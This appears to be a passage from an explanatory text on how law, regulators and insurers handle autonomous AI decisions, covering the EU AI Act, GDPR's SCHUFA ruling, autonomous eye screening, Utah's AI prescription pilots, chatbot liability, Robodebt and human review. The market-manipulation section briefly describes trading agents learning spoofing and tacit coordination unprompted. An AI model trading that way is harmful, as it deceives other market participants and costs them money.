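The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on a list of high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and judging claims for public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they run. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

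Article 14 mostly amounts to level 3 on the oversight scale. It does not require a person to approve each decision, with one main exception. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This rule allows exemptions for police and border authorities.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Trading algorithms are not on the list, but the financial rules described earlier require humans to supervise them.

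Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human review and contest the result.

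In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every refusal. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

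The ruling makes the level of autonomy depend on how much the software influences the decision, not just on whether a person takes part. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score nearly always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice did not set a threshold for "strongly", so a lender whose staff overrule one score in ten can't be sure whether the ruling applies to it. The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, loosened its version in 2025. It now allows most significant automated decisions as long as people can obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

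### Permission for a single diagnosis

Medical regulators can limit a permission to one narrow task. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which checks images of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can cause blindness. It was the first device the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

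A staff member at a primary care practice photographs the patient's eyes with a specified camera. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. If the pictures are too poor, it gives no result. The original authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and the software does not test for other eye diseases.

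The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 such patients at 10 primary care sites. An independent centre graded separate, more detailed images of the same eyes, which professional photographers had taken. The researchers could compare the two results for 819 patients:

| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software referred the patient | 173 | 65 | 238 |
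| Software advised a test in 12 months | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The software caught 173 of the 198 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 89.5%. Both rates exceeded the targets set before the trial, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

A specialist will see the 65 patients referred unnecessarily and correct the mistake, but nobody reviews the 25 missed cases, about 4% of those the software cleared, until the next test. The disease usually progresses slowly, so a yearly test gives most of these patients another chance to be diagnosed, although the same software may miss the disease again.

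The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association also says developers of autonomous systems should bear this liability. Placing it on the family doctor would be hard to justify, because family doctors usually lack the training to check the result. The practice remains responsible for using the device as the FDA permits.

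### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Utah has instead waived its own rules for a trial period. In January 2026 it began a pilot with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections.

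Utah's pilot covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions and excludes ADHD drugs and injectables, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The chatbot reviews the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The chatbot cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's project page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

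Becker's Hospital Review reports that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software handles that class alone. Healthesystems instead describes the first phase as covering the first 250 patients in total. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals within one class, the rule of three would put the rate of such errors in that class at no more than 1.2%, with 95% confidence. But 250 renewals spread over 190 drugs would average little more than one per drug.

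In July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every renewal and the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). The program was then at level 2, although news reports had described it as AI acting without doctors.

In the first five months of Utah's prescription refill pilot, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, doctors would dispute about 65 recommended renewals per 1,000 requests, and without review those prescriptions would go to a pharmacy. The disputed renewals may not have been dangerous. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy knew of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's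 own analysis rated the disagreements no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

These results come from a small sample, and the doctors who judged the software work for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review. Before the launch, Doctronic told regulators that its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The figure for renewals was lower, which shows why a regulator should ask for evidence from the specific task it is about to permit.

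The state's medical licensing board objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026)). When the board called for a suspension, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it no longer applies once that phase ends. The state kept the program and dropped two drugs from the list.

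*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system. Injured patients keep their legal remedies against the company, which must also cover claims against the state offices involved. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the company's malpractice insurance holds the software to a physician's standard. The draft agreement leaves open how a court would judge whether the software had been negligent.

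A second pilot goes further by letting software issue new prescriptions. Nolla Health's app has done so for eight acne creams and gels since 5 October, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). A physician checks the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, which is level 2. For the next 400 patients, the software acts alone and a physician reviews its prescriptions weekly. After that, a physician reviews a sample of at least 10% of the prescriptions once a month.

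Those later checks do not lower the system from level 4, because the patient may already be using the cream. They can still reveal a repeated mistake. If the software makes the same error with 20 patients in a month, a 10% random sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. That is reasonable for a cream whose likely side effects are redness and peeling, but a poor safeguard for a drug that could kill the first patient who receives it by mistake.

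### Who compensates the victim

A trading firm is the simplest case, because it normally bears the losses from its algorithm's trades itself, as Knight Capital did.

The victim of a car crash is often a stranger, and the person in the driver's seat may have had no control. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 therefore requires an authorised company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, to answer to the regulator for how a self-driving vehicle behaves. If the vehicle needs someone aboard who can take over, that person is immune from prosecution for how it drives itself until they have had enough time to respond to a takeover request. A vehicle that needs nobody aboard must have a licensed operator. The government aims to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

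Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. So an injured pedestrian does not have to prove that the software was defective, which would require data and experts that only the company has.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found negligent misrepresentation, because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.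 It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The airline also argued that the correct policy was on another page of its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was reliable and another was not. The decision does not bind other courts, but it suggests the furniture shop would probably have to honour a refund its agent wrongly promised.

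A business in this position might want to recover its loss from the company that built the model. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. But it protects individuals and covers injury, property damage and lost data, not purely financial losses. It would help a patient injured by faulty software, but not a shop that paid out too many refunds. The shop has to rely on its contract with the vendor, which may limit what it can recover.

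### Market manipulation that nobody intended

The law can require compensation without proof of intent, but some offences depend on intent. US law, for example, defines spoofing as placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade. Spoofers do this to give other traders a false impression of demand.

The design of conventional software usually contains evidence of intent. In 2015 a US jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, partly because the programmer who wrote his software testified about what Coscia had asked for. But a reinforcement-learning agent might discover the same tactic by itself, as in the FMSB's hypothetical bond market, where the developers asked only for profit. Software cannot legally have a guilty mind, so there may be nobody to convict, even though other traders lose as much as they would to a deliberate spoofer.

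The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give misleading signals, whatever the trader intended. Regulators can therefore impose administrative penalties without proving intent, though criminal penalties are harder to obtain. European and US regulators can also punish a firm for failing to test or supervise its algorithm. A firm that notices its trading agent placing misleading orders and lets it continue can no longer claim ignorance.

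If liability depends on what a firm knew, the firm has a reason not to investigate a profitable strategy for manipulation. Making firms liable for any manipulation by their algorithms would remove that incentive, but it might also punish careful market makers, who cancel most of their orders for legitimate reasons. A duty to monitor for known patterns of manipulation is a compromise, but it would not cover patterns that nobody has identified yet, including the kind of tacit coordination that simulated trading programs have learned.

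### What insurers cover

Insurers can restrict autonomy without a change in the law, because few businesses will run a system whose uninsured errors could bankrupt them. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion, for any use of AI, in policies that protect directors and professionals.

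Verisk's exclusions depend on the technology used, not the level of oversight. A defamation claim over a message drafted by a language model could be excluded even if an employee approved the message. The exclusion would not apply to a conventional trading algorithm, even an unsupervised one. General liability policies also mostly do not cover purely financial losses, so covering a case like Moffatt's would require a different kind of policy.

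Other insurers sell cover for AI. Since 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London have offered a policy, developed with the start-up Armilla, that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. A fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% could trigger a payment, though a single mistake might not. An insurer has to measure the system's performance before it can write such a policy, which gives the customer a reason to collect evidence too.

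Insurers are cautious partly because many customers may fail together. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year, plus or minus about $2 million. If all the businesses use one model, and a fault in it hits all of them in one year out of 100, the average is still $10 million a year, but the bad year costs $1 billion. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, raises the same concern about an outage or fault at a model provider shared by banks, which could affect all of them at once.

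### The Mills Review and agents in retail finance

The Mills Review, published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in July 2026, examines what happens when consumers as well as firms delegate financial decisions to AI. Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, led the review. It uses the five user-role levels of Feng and colleagues and concludes that existing rules work well at L1 to L3, where people still direct the work, but come under pressure at L4 and L5.

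One of those rules is the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals personally accountable for taking "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches. Reasonable steps are harder to identify when an outside company supplies the model and the model's behaviour changes over time. The review recommends that the FCA clarify how the rules apply, monitor how far firms move towards L5 and adapt the rules if necessary, but it does not recommend replacing the regime.

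For agents that act for consumers, the review proposes a framework with verifiable identities, records of what the agent did, clear liability and a mandate the customer can revoke. It gives the example of an agent that books a standard train ticket from London to Cardiff for the same evening. Suppose the customer's mandate allows up to £80. If the agent tries to buy a £150 ticket, the payment system can block it. If the agent spends £60 on a train that leaves before the customer's last meeting ends, it has made a mistake while staying within the mandate. The mandate doesn't determine who pays for that mistake.

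Mills prefers to develop these standards through Open Finance, the UK's plan to let customers share their financial data between firms, but concedes that AI may spread faster than the plan matures. Mills also recommends that the FCA examine, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose chatbots for financial decisions. About 26% of consumers trust these chatbots for financial advice, but few realise that the formal routes to compensation will not apply.

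In a survey for the FCA, a fifth of people, equivalent to 11 million UK adults, said they were likely to use AI that acts by itself within preset goals. In the same research, 67% worried about a lack of protection if something went wrong, according to Mondaq's *Report Issued By The Mills Review*. The Mills Review's recommendations are not yet policy, since the FCA's board and executives decide which to adopt. Mills writes that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well" with the current rules or with British attitudes.

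### Whether the law should require a reviewer

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows why automated decisions may need a human reviewer. From 2015, the government used software to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 income discrepancies a year before raising any debts. The automated system soon started about 20,000 cases a week and left people to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government later repaid or cancelled about A$1.7 billion of debts for more than 400,000 people.

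A right to appeal was not enough for people who depended on benefits, because many did not know how the software had calculated the debt and could not afford to fight it. They also could not switch to another government the way customers can leave a careless shop. This is the strongest argument for requiring a person to check a decision before it takes effect.

The main objection is that human review may be nominal. The experiments with radiologists and coding agents showed that reviewers miss many errors when a machine is usually right. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government software in 2022 and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight those policies require. He also warned that such policies can make flawed software seem acceptable and shift blame to the reviewer. SCHUFA's critics could raise the same objection about a bank employee who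 always follows the score when signing off on a decision.

Required review can also keep a useful system from people who need it. In a trial published in 2024, researchers randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an immediate eye test by autonomous AI or to a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an eye test, compared with 22% of the second. If the software caught 87% of cases in the first group, as it did in adults, even a specialist who never made a mistake would find a much smaller share in the second, about 22%, assuming those who attended were typical. The trial measured completed tests, not saved eyesight, but requiring every patient to see a specialist first would probably have left more disease undetected.

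The two cases call for different rules. Robodebt's software relied on a flawed calculation that its operators had never validated, while the eye software had passed a trial against an independent standard. A regulator could require human review by default and let an operator remove it for a given task after showing that the system makes serious errors no more often alone than with a reviewer. Utah's staged pilots come close to this, but they count reviewed prescriptions and may not test the reviewers. Planting some unsafe renewals, as airports add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans, would show how much protection patients would lose without the doctors' review.
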